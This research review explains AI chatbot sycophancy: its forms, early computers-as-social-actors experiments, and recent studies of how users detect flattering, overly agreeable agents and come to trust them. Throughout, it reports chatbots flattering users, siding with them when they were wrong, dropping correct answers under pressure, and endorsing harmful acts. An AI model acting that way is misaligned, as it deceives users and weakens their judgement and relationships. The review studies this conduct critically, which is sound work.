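# How overly agreeable chatbots affect users' perceptions, trust and engagement

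## What an overly agreeable agent does and how its effects are tested

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, flatter them or validate their choices more than the evidence or the users' own interests warrant. In ordinary use, the word implies a motive. The dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describe a sycophant as someone who flatters powerful people to get something from them. Most AI researchers now use the term for a pattern in what a model writes, without assuming an intention behind it. The pattern probably comes from training, because companies adjust their models towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters often prefer agreement.

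Early studies counted how often models were overly agreeable. Newer experiments test whether users notice this behavior and whether it makes them think better or worse of the agent.

### Four behaviours in one reply

Suppose a user writes, "I'm quitting my job next month. I have no savings, but I'll find something better quickly." An overly agreeable agent can respond badly in at least four ways.

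When a user decides to quit a job without savings, an overly agreeable agent may change its position to match, giving only the reasons for quitting after earlier giving reasons for and against. This is called stance adaptation. The agent may also offer unearned praise, such as "Few people have your courage", when nothing in the user's message shows courage. It may validate the user, saying that the frustration behind the plan is fully justified, while knowing nothing about the job. Or it may abandon a correct answer. For example, if the last pay cheque is $3,000 and living costs are $2,000 a month, the agent may correctly calculate that the money will last about six weeks, then apologise and agree when the user insists on three months.

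Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted such behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person. Abandoning a correct answer and adapting a stance both concern the user's position, which can be checked in the first case and is a matter of opinion in the second. Praise and validation concern the user as a person. Most of the papers (44) dealt with giving way on facts, where there is a correct answer to check against, and 30 dealt with adopting opinions, but only 12 dealt with open praise and 11 with open validation of feelings. The review also describes less obvious forms. For instance, an agent that helps with a resignation letter without mentioning rent leaves the user's weak premise unchallenged, even though it hasn't explicitly endorsed it.

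These behaviours can occur separately. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, an agent can call the user brilliant, confirm the answer, or do both. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims each had a distinct direction in the internal activity of several models. Pushing the activity along one direction changed that behaviour and barely affected the others. Most of this evidence comes from sums and simple facts rather than personal conversations, such as one about quitting a job. However, a similar difference appears between two sycophantic agents, one mild and one extreme, that Naveed and Fain (2026) built for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Both validated users in 94% of replies to a set of social questions, but under repeated pressure from a user who was wrong, the mild agent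 still ended with the right answer on 45% of questions and the extreme one on 9%.

An agent can be polite and warm without being overly agreeable. For example, "That job sounds exhausting. Before you give notice, how would you pay the rent?" is kind but doesn't endorse the plan to quit. Agreement isn't always a fault either, and would be accurate here if the user had a year's savings and a signed offer elsewhere. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish sycophancy from empathy, because empathy requires some understanding of the other person's situation and sycophancy only copies its outward signs. They also point out that a reply can be sycophantic without containing any false statements.

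In practice, sycophancy is not always easy to separate from similar behaviours. When Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Individual experts disagreed widely. This matters for experiments because an agent built to be agreeable is usually also warmer, and users may be responding to the warmth.

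### Computers as social actors

Researchers studied flattery by machines well before language models. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are machines, a hypothesis known as "computers are social actors". In a seminar abstract, *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992), he reported that even experienced computer users followed rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self" when they judged a computer's performance.

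Nass's group usually took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again. People tend to review someone more kindly when that person asks for the review face to face than when a third party asks. In a 1994 experiment, participants took a lesson from a desktop computer that then praised its own teaching. Those who rated the lesson on that same computer gave it 5.6 on average, and those who rated it on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. Nass and his collaborators explained such results by evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures, and mostly other people, gave off rich social cues, so people respond to those cues automatically, without first judging what is producing them.

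Small cues seemed to be enough for people to perceive a personality in a computer. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) kept the information from a computer constant and varied only its style. One version gave confident commands and went first, while the other made hesitant suggestions and went second. The 48 participants recognised the first as dominant and the second as submissive. Present-day experiments on agreeable chatbots use much the same method with better technology.

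People like those who flatter them, often even when they doubt the compliment. If this response is automatic, it follows from the hypothesis that praise should also work when it comes from a program, which cannot hold an opinion of anyone. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested this with 41 people who worked on a task with a computer. One group received praise they took to be sincere, another received flattery they knew had nothing to do with their performance, and a third received generic feedback. The flattered group felt better, judged their own work more favourably and thought more highly of the computer than the generic-feedback group did, and their responses resembled those of the sincerely praised group. With about 14 people per group, the experiment could show that flattery from a machine has an effect, but could give only a rough idea of its size.

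The strong version of the hypothesis has not held up. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the 1994 politeness experiment with 132 participants, against 20 in the original comparison, and found an average rating of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar argues that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, but concedes that participants today may assume the two computers share data, and so be polite to both. People also don't treat a program quite as they treat a person. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003), 130 students discussed a survival puzzle with a partner whose replies were scripted. Those who believed the partner was another student made an average of 11.9 remarks directed at the relationship, such as compliments or expressions of agreement, compared with 2.8 among those who believed it was a program.

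Neither result settles the matter for chatbots, which converse far more fluently than 1990s desktop programs. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots adapt to the user. Only new experiments can establish how much of the flattery effect carries over to chatbots.

### The standard experiment

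Most of these experiments follow the same plan. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) is a good example. The researchers made four agents from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a user doesn't see. Two agents adapted their stance to the user's. If the user was sceptical about self-driving cars, the prompt told the agent to "focus solely on limitations and potential risks". The other two gave arguments on both sides throughout. Within each pair, one agent praised the user and the other was neutral and professional. The researchers chose self-driving cars because opinion in a preliminary survey was almost evenly split, 45% positive and 40% negative.

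A computer then assigned each participant to one agent at random, so the groups differed beforehand only by chance, and a reliable difference in their ratings afterwards must come from the prompts. Participants chatted for 5.8 minutes on average and filled in a questionnaire, and 224 of them passed the quality checks. The questionnaire included a manipulation check, which tests whether people perceived the difference that the researchers had built in. Participants did perceive it, but only slightly. On seven-point scales, the adaptive agents scored 4.58 for changing their opinions, against 4.01 for the consistent ones, and the complimentary agents scored 4.97 for friendliness and praise, against 4.81 for the others.

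The praising agents were also instructed to be warm and conversational, so any effect of praise in this design includes an effect of tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* by giving all their agents the same instructions on tone and varying only how the agents responded to the user's views.

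Other designs make different trade-offs between control and realism. Rehani and colleagues had participants read somebody else's conversation and rate the chatbot in it. This lets researchers show many people the same words, but the readers have no plans of their own at stake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used hypothetical scenarios in one study and had people discuss a real conflict from their own past in another. One study by Ibrahim and colleagues went further by asking participants to hold 12 conversations over three weeks, which is still rare.

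### What the researchers measure

Five outcomes recur. The quoted items come from Sun and Wang, whose questionnaire is typical.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to rely on the agent | Ratings from "unreliable" to "reliable"; ratings of care; whether users follow its advice |
| Engagement | Involvement with the agent | Enjoyment, effort, message length, number of turns, intention to return, actual return |
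| Perceived authenticity | The impression that responses are sincere and not put on to please | Disagreement with "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere" |
| Psychological reactance | Irritation and counter-arguing when people feel pushed towards a view or action | How "irritated" or "annoyed" users feel; whether they looked for flaws |
| Social presence | The feeling of being in contact with someone, not only operating a tool | Agreement with "There is a sense of human contact in the LLM agent" |

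These labels cover varied measures. Sun and Wang score two kinds of trust separately because a user can find an agent caring and still not trust its arithmetic. Their authenticity scale includes an item on whether the responses "felt artificial", so a low score may mean that the agent seemed insincere or only that it seemed like a machine. The number of turns is weak evidence about engagement when a study allows it to vary only a little. Naveed and Fain found no difference between agreeable and less agreeable agents in the number of exchanges, but they told participants to have at least four per discussion, and the software stopped at seven. A fault let some people finish early, and the average was 3.4.

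To compare results across different scales, researchers commonly report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had talked to a sycophantic agent rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, 0.19 points lower than the 5.70 reported by people who had talked to a neutral agent. The reported effect size, d, was 0.20 in magnitude, meaning that the group averages differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by convention. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

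### Why the comparison matters

Every d describes a gap between two agents, and the second one matters as much as the first. Researchers have compared agreeable agents with neutral agents, which present several views and endorse none; with challenging agents, which question the user's view; and with default agents, commercial models without added instructions. Write A, N and C for the average ratings of the agreeable, neutral and challenging agents. Then

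A − C = (A − N) + (N − C)

Rehani and colleagues compared a flattering agent with one that disputed the user's view. A study with only these two agents cannot separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of being challenged. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues chose a neutral agent as their main comparison. Leaving out any instruction to agree was not enough to make the agent neutral, so they passed each reply through the model a second time to remove leftover validation.

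Default agents are a problematic baseline because they still validate users to some extent. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind a sequence of numbers that began 2, 4, 6. After each guess, an agent supplied another sequence. One version chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, another chose sequences that contradicted it, and a default version had no instructions on how to choose. Over three rounds, participants' confidence in their guess, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.5 points with the confirming agent and by 5.4 with the default, and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming agent. The effect of the same confirming agent was therefore 4.1 points when compared with the default (d = 0.19, not statistically significant) and 30.1 points when compared with the disconfirming agent (d = 1.04).

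Users' approval shows the same pattern. Naveed and Fain compared their two sycophantic agents with a default agent and an "objective" agent instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On a five-point scale of respectfulness, users rated the objective agent about 0.8 points below both the default and the extreme sycophant, while the default and the sycophants did not differ significantly. The study would therefore have found a strong preference for sycophancy if it had used only the objective agent for comparison, but no significant gain in approval from extra sycophancy if it had used only the default.

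Naveed and Fain suggest that the default scored so well partly because it was already sycophantic, which their tests of the model support. The rating scale may also have played a part, because the extreme sycophant averaged 4.47 out of 5, which left little room for any agent to score higher. The objective agent was also not neutral in the sense used here. It was prompted to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, and users might find any of these disrespectful.

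Default agents also change over time because companies update their models often. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. If an experiment finds no difference between an agreeable agent and the default, it has tested only one release of one product as the default. Repeating the experiment with the next release may produce a different result, even if users respond to agreeableness exactly as before.

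## How users recognise excessive agreement

The same words can express deserved or excessive agreement, so users can't judge by the wording alone. They have to compare the reply with what they already know, with a source that wasn't given their opinion, or with what the chatbot said before they shared that opinion. Excessive praise is easier to recognise because its wording can be extravagant. Sun, who ran the self-driving car experiment with Wang, says in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* that people often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to notice when a chatbot changes its stance in a neutral tone.

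### What a single reply reveals

In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reply on its own shows about excessive agreement. They asked 17 models for a verdict on everyday topics, such as whether cleaning up after pets is good or bad. They asked each question 30 times in neutral terms and kept only the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they started a new conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference but offered no new information. Between 5% and 56% of the new replies switched to the user's side, depending on the model.

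The researchers then tested whether software could detect these reversals from the reply alone. Two small language models without special training were right 55% and 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best detector trained on such replies averaged 65%. The researchers had made the task hard by telling the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed giveaways such as "I like your choice". A real user also sees more than the detectors did, including their own question. But few users ask the same question neutrally first, and without that answer they can't know that the agent has reversed its position.

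### Why novices miss it

People usually ask for advice on subjects they don't know well, so they are least able to check the answer when they most need an independent opinion. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 24 students who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The chatbots were otherwise alike, and the researchers didn't tell the students whether the two differed.

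The students did worse with the confirming chatbot but rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When the researchers asked what differences they had noticed, seven described something related to agreement, five mentioned other features such as formatting or tone, and twelve noticed no differences. Some blamed themselves, including one student who thought the confirming chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Another said that an expert would easily spot wrong information, but that here "I can't really tell if they were giving me wrong info".

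The students rated the correcting chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas, so they noticed part of the difference even if they didn't describe it. Twelve of them also remembered everyday chatbots contradicting themselves while always agreeing with the user. They knew that chatbots can be too agreeable, but most didn't recognise it in the conversation they had just had.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is more optimistic. In an experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, chatbot users with opposite inclinations ended up closer together than similar people who hadn't used one. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users expect some bias and discount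 it. Users also rated a more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests they noticed at least some difference.

The experiment inferred this discounting from people's choices, which have another possible explanation. Even a one-sided chatbot supplies facts and some counterarguments, and these could bring people closer together without anyone noticing the bias. The two studies are compatible if people can learn to discount agreement without being able to identify it. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the confirming chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who used language models often, but those students were no more likely than others to describe what was wrong with it.

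### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticised sycophancy research for not evaluating human perception. Over three studies, Rehani and colleagues developed the Social Sycophancy Scale, a questionnaire for evaluating it.

The researchers began their scale with 30 statements about a chatbot, covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy, including agreement, deference, hedging and inauthenticity. In the first study, 291 people each read one of 16 conversations about stressful situations and rated the chatbot. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer in similar ways, and found three groups. They dropped the statements about sincerity and naturalness because the answers to these had no consistent relation to the answers to the others. The scale therefore leaves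 out insincerity, although most of the dictionary definitions they had collected mention or imply it.

In the second study, another 291 people read conversations in which a chatbot either agreed with and flattered the user or challenged the user's view. The researchers used the results to choose eight items. A third study, with 295 people and different conversations, confirmed that dividing the items into three groups fitted the answers better than treating them as one. The means below come from the second study and are on a scale from 1 to 5. For a reversed item, a higher rating lowers the score.

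| Factor | Items | Agreeable agent | Challenging agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint; disagreed with the user (reversed); questioned the user's assumptions (reversed) | 4.46 | 2.70 |
| Obsequiousness | Flattered excessively; seemed eager to please; tried to get into the user's good graces | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; seemed excited to engage with the user | 3.93 | 3.51 |
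| Whole scale | All eight items | 4.09 | 2.70 |

Readers had little trouble telling the two agents apart. The third study found a smaller but still large gap on the whole scale, 3.94 versus 2.92. Neither study included a neutral agent, which might have been harder to distinguish from the agreeable one.

The three items for Uncritical Agreement measure whether the chatbot agreed, but not whether it should have. If a user correctly says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the chatbot confirms it, the chatbot would score high on this factor. The scale's main advantage is that it can be used where there is no correct answer, but it can't distinguish excessive agreement from deserved agreement.

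Rehani and colleagues also correlated the scores with readers' impressions of the chatbot. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Readers who saw more sycophancy also tended to see more empathy (0.32 in the second study and 0.24 in the third). The correlation with trust was close to zero (−0.08 and −0.11), but only because two parts of the scale were related to trust in opposite ways. Obsequiousness went with lower trust (−0.26 and −0.34) and Excitement with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25), while Uncritical Agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02).

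These correlations suggest that readers hold grovelling against a chatbot much more than agreement. They don't establish causation, since a reader who already distrusts a chatbot may interpret its friendliness as an attempt to please. But if the pattern is causal, a chatbot could agree with everything a user says and lose little trust, provided it didn't grovel.

### Five levels of validation

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) treats sycophancy as a matter of degree, with five levels ranging from criticising the user's view to glorifying it. The examples here are invented and concern a user who reported a colleague to their manager over a missed deadline.

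| Level | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticises the user's view | "Did you talk to him before you went to your manager?" |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it | "Reporting him may speed things up, but it may also damage trust." |
| Affirmative | Supports it to a limited, socially appropriate extent | "I can see why you were frustrated. A word with him first might still have helped." |
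| Sycophantic | Takes the user's side and praises the user | "You were right to report him, and you handled it very well." |
| Hyper-Sycophantic | Endorses the view completely and glorifies it | "Your integrity is extraordinary. Your team is lucky to have you." |

Yu and Rau used a language model to write responses at each level to imagined conflicts, and three experts checked that the levels differed. Then 501 people rated responses to personal conflicts and 502 rated responses to conflicts at work. The ratings included a six-item Perceived AI Sycophancy Scale. One item was "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective", and another was about whether the assistant would have agreed even if the user had clearly been wrong.

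Perceived sycophancy rose with the assistant's level of agreeableness, most steeply between Affirmative and Sycophantic. Participants seemed to treat mild support as ordinary politeness and to become suspicious when the assistant took their side and praised them.

Trust and perceived competence rose from the Critical level, peaked at Neutral or Affirmative depending on the type of conflict, and had fallen by the Sycophantic level. They therefore peaked at or just before the point where perceived sycophancy jumped. The fall was clearest in work conflicts. Perceived warmth generally peaked at Affirmative, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again at the Hyper-Sycophantic level, perhaps because people wanted someone on their side.

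The curve for trust and competence is real but probably shallow. Yu and Rau's test statistics imply that the response level explains about 25% of the variation in perceived sycophancy not explained by other factors in their analysis, but only 2% to 3% for trust and competence. Participants clearly noticed that some responses were more sycophantic than others, but this changed their trust only a little.

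Praise and one-sided agreement both increase at the Sycophantic level, so the experiment can't show which lowered trust. Rehani and colleagues' correlations suggest it was the praise. The same overlap may explain why all six of Yu and Rau's items formed a single factor, whereas the Social Sycophancy Scale has three. If responses that agree more also flatter more, people's ratings of agreement and flattery will rise together. Participants also read a series of responses, so they could compare them, unlike someone talking to a single chatbot.

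### What Reddit users noticed and tried

Regular users can make their own comparisons over weeks or months. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They read the discussions for recurring themes, then used keywords to estimate how common each theme was.

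Users most readily mentioned cues in the wording. They complained about replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Beautiful", called ordinary ideas brilliant, or closed with offers that began "Would you like me to". These cues are easy to spot but are weak evidence of excessive agreement. A reply can open with a silly compliment and then give an accurate answer, and an offer of further help isn't agreement.

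Some users devised tests for excessive agreement. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. This is a good test because the user already knows what the answer should be, so it works only on subjects the user understands.

Other users pretended to be someone else. Naveed and Fain tested something similar by measuring how a default agent's feedback on a piece of work changed with what the user said about it. When the user claimed to have written the work, the feedback became more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 45.6% when the user denied writing it. Presenting your own work as a stranger's is therefore a sensible way to get a less flattering opinion.

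Users also compared ChatGPT with other chatbots, search engines, books and its own earlier versions. Another chatbot is a useful check only if it is less agreeable or the user hasn't revealed what they want to hear. Comparisons with earlier versions often depend on memory, which can be unreliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, although OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update that month.

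Rewording a question is a quick way to check for excessive agreement, but the result is easy to misinterpret. One user told a chatbot that they had felt unwell after eating a banana and asked whether bananas are an allergen, then asked about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. The second answer was more balanced, so the user concluded that the first had followed their expectations. But the answers may have differed because the second question left out the symptoms, which a good answer should take into account. Answers also vary by chance, which is why Jiang and colleagues asked each neutral question 30 times. Users could run a fairer test by changing only the opinion they state and asking each version several times.

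Once users had noticed the behaviour, many tried to change it:

- They wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and correct mistakes.
- They asked neutral questions that didn't hint at a preferred answer, or asked directly, "What am I overlooking?"
- They changed the form of the instructions, for example by saying what replies should contain instead of what to avoid, or by replacing "You are" with the command "Be".
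- They defined a mode that they could switch on with one word, or one that limited replies to the bare answer.
- They skipped the compliments, moved to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

The only evidence that these methods work is users' own reports, which conflict. One student in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had told ChatGPT to put honesty before validation and said it made no difference. Telling a chatbot to be critical has another weakness. The chatbot is still giving users what they asked for, and it may criticise good work as readily as bad.

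Users who noticed sycophancy differed in how they felt about it. Some wanted the affirmation, including people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and one compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. Others in the same forum described becoming dependent on validation. One person had built their confidence in a project on ChatGPT's praise and gave the project up after deciding that the praise was worthless.

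The study can't show how common these reactions are. Its sample leaves out users who never noticed ChatGPT's flattery, and Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more technically skilled than the public. Noshin and colleagues classed 9.96% of the discussions as positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% as negative, but they matched words against a list of emotional terms, a method that can't reliably detect sarcasm. Their 73 search terms also included "letter", "press" and "somewhat", which occur in discussions of almost anything. The similar percentages are therefore not evidence that users are evenly divided. The researchers also had no independent check on the chatbot's replies, so the posts can't show that users were right each time they called one sycophantic.

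### Reading a conversation and being in it

In their studies, Rehani and colleagues asked readers to judge a chatbot that was flattering somebody else. They suggest that an outsider may notice flattery more readily, because people who think their own view is sensible will take agreement with it as good judgement. Results from live conversations fit this idea. Cheng and colleagues found that participants who discussed real conflicts from their own lives rated a sycophantic agent's responses about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic agent's, and trusted the sycophantic agent more.

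However, the studies differ in more than who rated the responses. Cheng and colleagues found the same 9% advantage when participants only considered hypothetical scenarios, so the effect doesn't require a live conversation. The style of the flattery may matter as much. Yu and Rau's most sycophantic responses were effusive, while the agent in the live conversations treated the user's actions as justified without heavy praise. None of these studies had users and outside readers rate the same conversation, which would be a direct test.

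Another approach is to warn users that a chatbot may be sycophantic. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic agent. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the agent "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Compared with people who saw no banner, they rated the agent slightly less objective (d = −0.11) and trusted its moral character slightly less (d = −0.18). They felt just as understood and validated, and were about as sure that they had been in the right. The researchers suggest that a general warning may not seem personally relevant, because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

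## Why users like and trust an agent that agrees with them

Agreement could lead users to approve of an agent in at least three ways. It may make users feel better about themselves, and they may credit the agent for that feeling. It may make the agent seem competent, because an adviser who reaches the user's own conclusion seems to have reasoned well. Or it may only spare users the discomfort of having their position challenged.

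These explanations predict different results. If users' view of themselves matters most, praise should increase liking and trust even when the agent says nothing about their opinions. If agreement signals competence, it should raise ratings of the agent's ability. If the absence of a threat matters most, users should like and trust an agreeable agent much more than a critical one but hardly more than a neutral one.

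To establish one of these routes, researchers would have to measure or change the middle step and show that it accounts for users' approval. The experiments below mostly measured how users rated the agent after it behaved a certain way. Some also measured a possible middle step, such as how users rated their own work, but its link to approval is still an inference.

### Praise without agreement

The experiment by Fogg and Nass is the usual evidence for the first route. Miura and Nittono later reused its task in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* and describe how it worked. Each of the 41 participants thought of an animal and answered the computer's yes-or-no questions about it until the computer guessed. If the guess was wrong, the participant typed in a new question to help the computer next time. The computer then either praised that question or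 gave plain feedback.

As described earlier, even participants who knew the praise meant nothing felt better and thought more highly of their own work and the computer. Nass adds in his later book, *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, that they considered the flattering computer as smart as the one whose praise was supposedly accurate, although they knew it could not evaluate them.

In the experiment, flattered users thought better of both themselves and the computer. This fits the first route, but a good mood could also have raised both ratings separately. Asking users may not settle which explanation is right. According to an account of Nass's work on a blog of The Chronicle of Higher Education, users angrily denied that the flattery had affected them.

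The small sample is a particular problem for the claim that flattery works as well as sincere praise. With about 14 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is roughly

1.96 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 0.74

Even if the flattered and sincerely praised groups had given identical average ratings, sincere praise could still be better by up to 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. With this margin of error, only large differences would be statistically significant, so the significant ones probably overstate the true effect.

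Later experiments with the same game had mixed results. Miura and Nittono ran it with 60 Japanese students and told them that the computer's feedback was random. The computer mostly praised their questions, mostly criticised them or displayed no message. On a seven-point friendliness scale, used to measure liking, the praising computer averaged 4.61, the silent one 4.58 and the critical one 3.69. Compared with no message, criticism lowered liking by 0.89 points, while praise raised it by only 0.03.

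Praise made the students calmer, but it had no significant effect on their self-esteem or on how they rated their own performance. This is only weak evidence against the first route, because the researchers excluded ten students with extreme answers, which left about 17 per group, and so could have missed a moderate benefit. In their other experiment, a quiz with 72 students, the praising computer scored slightly lower than the silent one on traits such as being responsible and sensible (3.52 against 4.11), and some students said its feedback was irritating or hard to believe. Miura and Nittono suspect that these students took lines such as "As expected of you" as sarcasm.

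In *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, Johnson and Gardner (2005) summarise a third test of the game, which they had run with their colleague Wiles. Flattery improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer's performance, but only among those with a lot of computer experience, who also tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth. The researchers' informal survey had found that most people expected the opposite. The result also counts against Heyselaar's argument that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. According to Miura and Nittono, however, even these experienced users didn't like the computer more when it flattered them.

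In all three tests of the game, praise made at least some people feel better, but it raised their opinion of the computer less consistently. Comparing praise with criticism can hide this inconsistency. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) recalls his own experiment, in which computers praised or criticised people after easy or hard tasks. People responded much better to praise, but they may have liked the praise, disliked the criticism, or both.

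None of these computers agreed or disagreed with the user's beliefs. The results show how praise affects people, but an agent that supports a user's side in an argument may affect them differently.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of support in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users and professional advice columnists had already answered, measuring how often the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do.

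The paper's summary says that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a wording that understates the gap. The human advisers affirmed the user 39% of the time, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%. But in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the rates for individual models range from 77% to 94% and average 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The 49% is therefore a difference in percentage points, probably averaged with the results for two other sets of prompts.

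These rates leave out most of the answers, because the researchers counted only those that clearly approved or clearly disapproved. In the preprint's full counts, GPT-4o clearly approved in 19% of all its answers and clearly disapproved in 2%, while the human advisers approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The gap between GPT-4o and the humans therefore comes more from how rarely the model told people they were wrong than from how often it approved.

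One of the other two sets of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The other set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the acts on which they took a clear position, but the researchers had no human answers for comparison. They tested models available by August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

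### What happens when an agent takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum. In one such conflict, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply was warm or impersonal, and the second (801 people) varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

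In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an agent over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the agent to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

The table gives the estimated difference between the supportive and critical versions, in points on scales with seven or eight steps. The first column is for replies in the impersonal style.

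| Outcome | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the agent's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the agent's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
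| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people discussed their own conflicts, the supportive agent increased their belief that they had been in the right by about 25% and reduced their willingness to apologise or make amends by about 10%. The smaller effects make sense, since people know more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's and have usually already made up their minds. After one conversation, participants were also 13% more inclined to return to the supportive agent, but this was a stated intention, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone came back.

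The agent's verdict alone seems to have produced the effect on making amends. Its advice probably wasn't the cause, because the researchers had instructed both versions not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. The supportive agent also kept the conversation on the user. It raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical agent did so much more often.

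The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a supportive reply. In the imagined conflicts, the researchers asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so participants were partly restating the verdict they had just read. The letters are still closer to real behaviour than answers on a rating scale.

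After talking to the supportive agent, users viewed their own conduct more favorably and trusted the agent more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the improved self-view helps to increase trust, because people enjoy seeing themselves as decent and may come to trust whatever supports that image. They cite earlier research on how much people value flattering beliefs about themselves, but they didn't test whether the improved self-view increased trust.

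The second experiment suggests that trust and influence are partly separate. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person rather than an AI had written it, by 1.09 points for integrity and 0.56 for ability. But the supposed author made no significant difference to how much being told they were right changed their view of the conflict.

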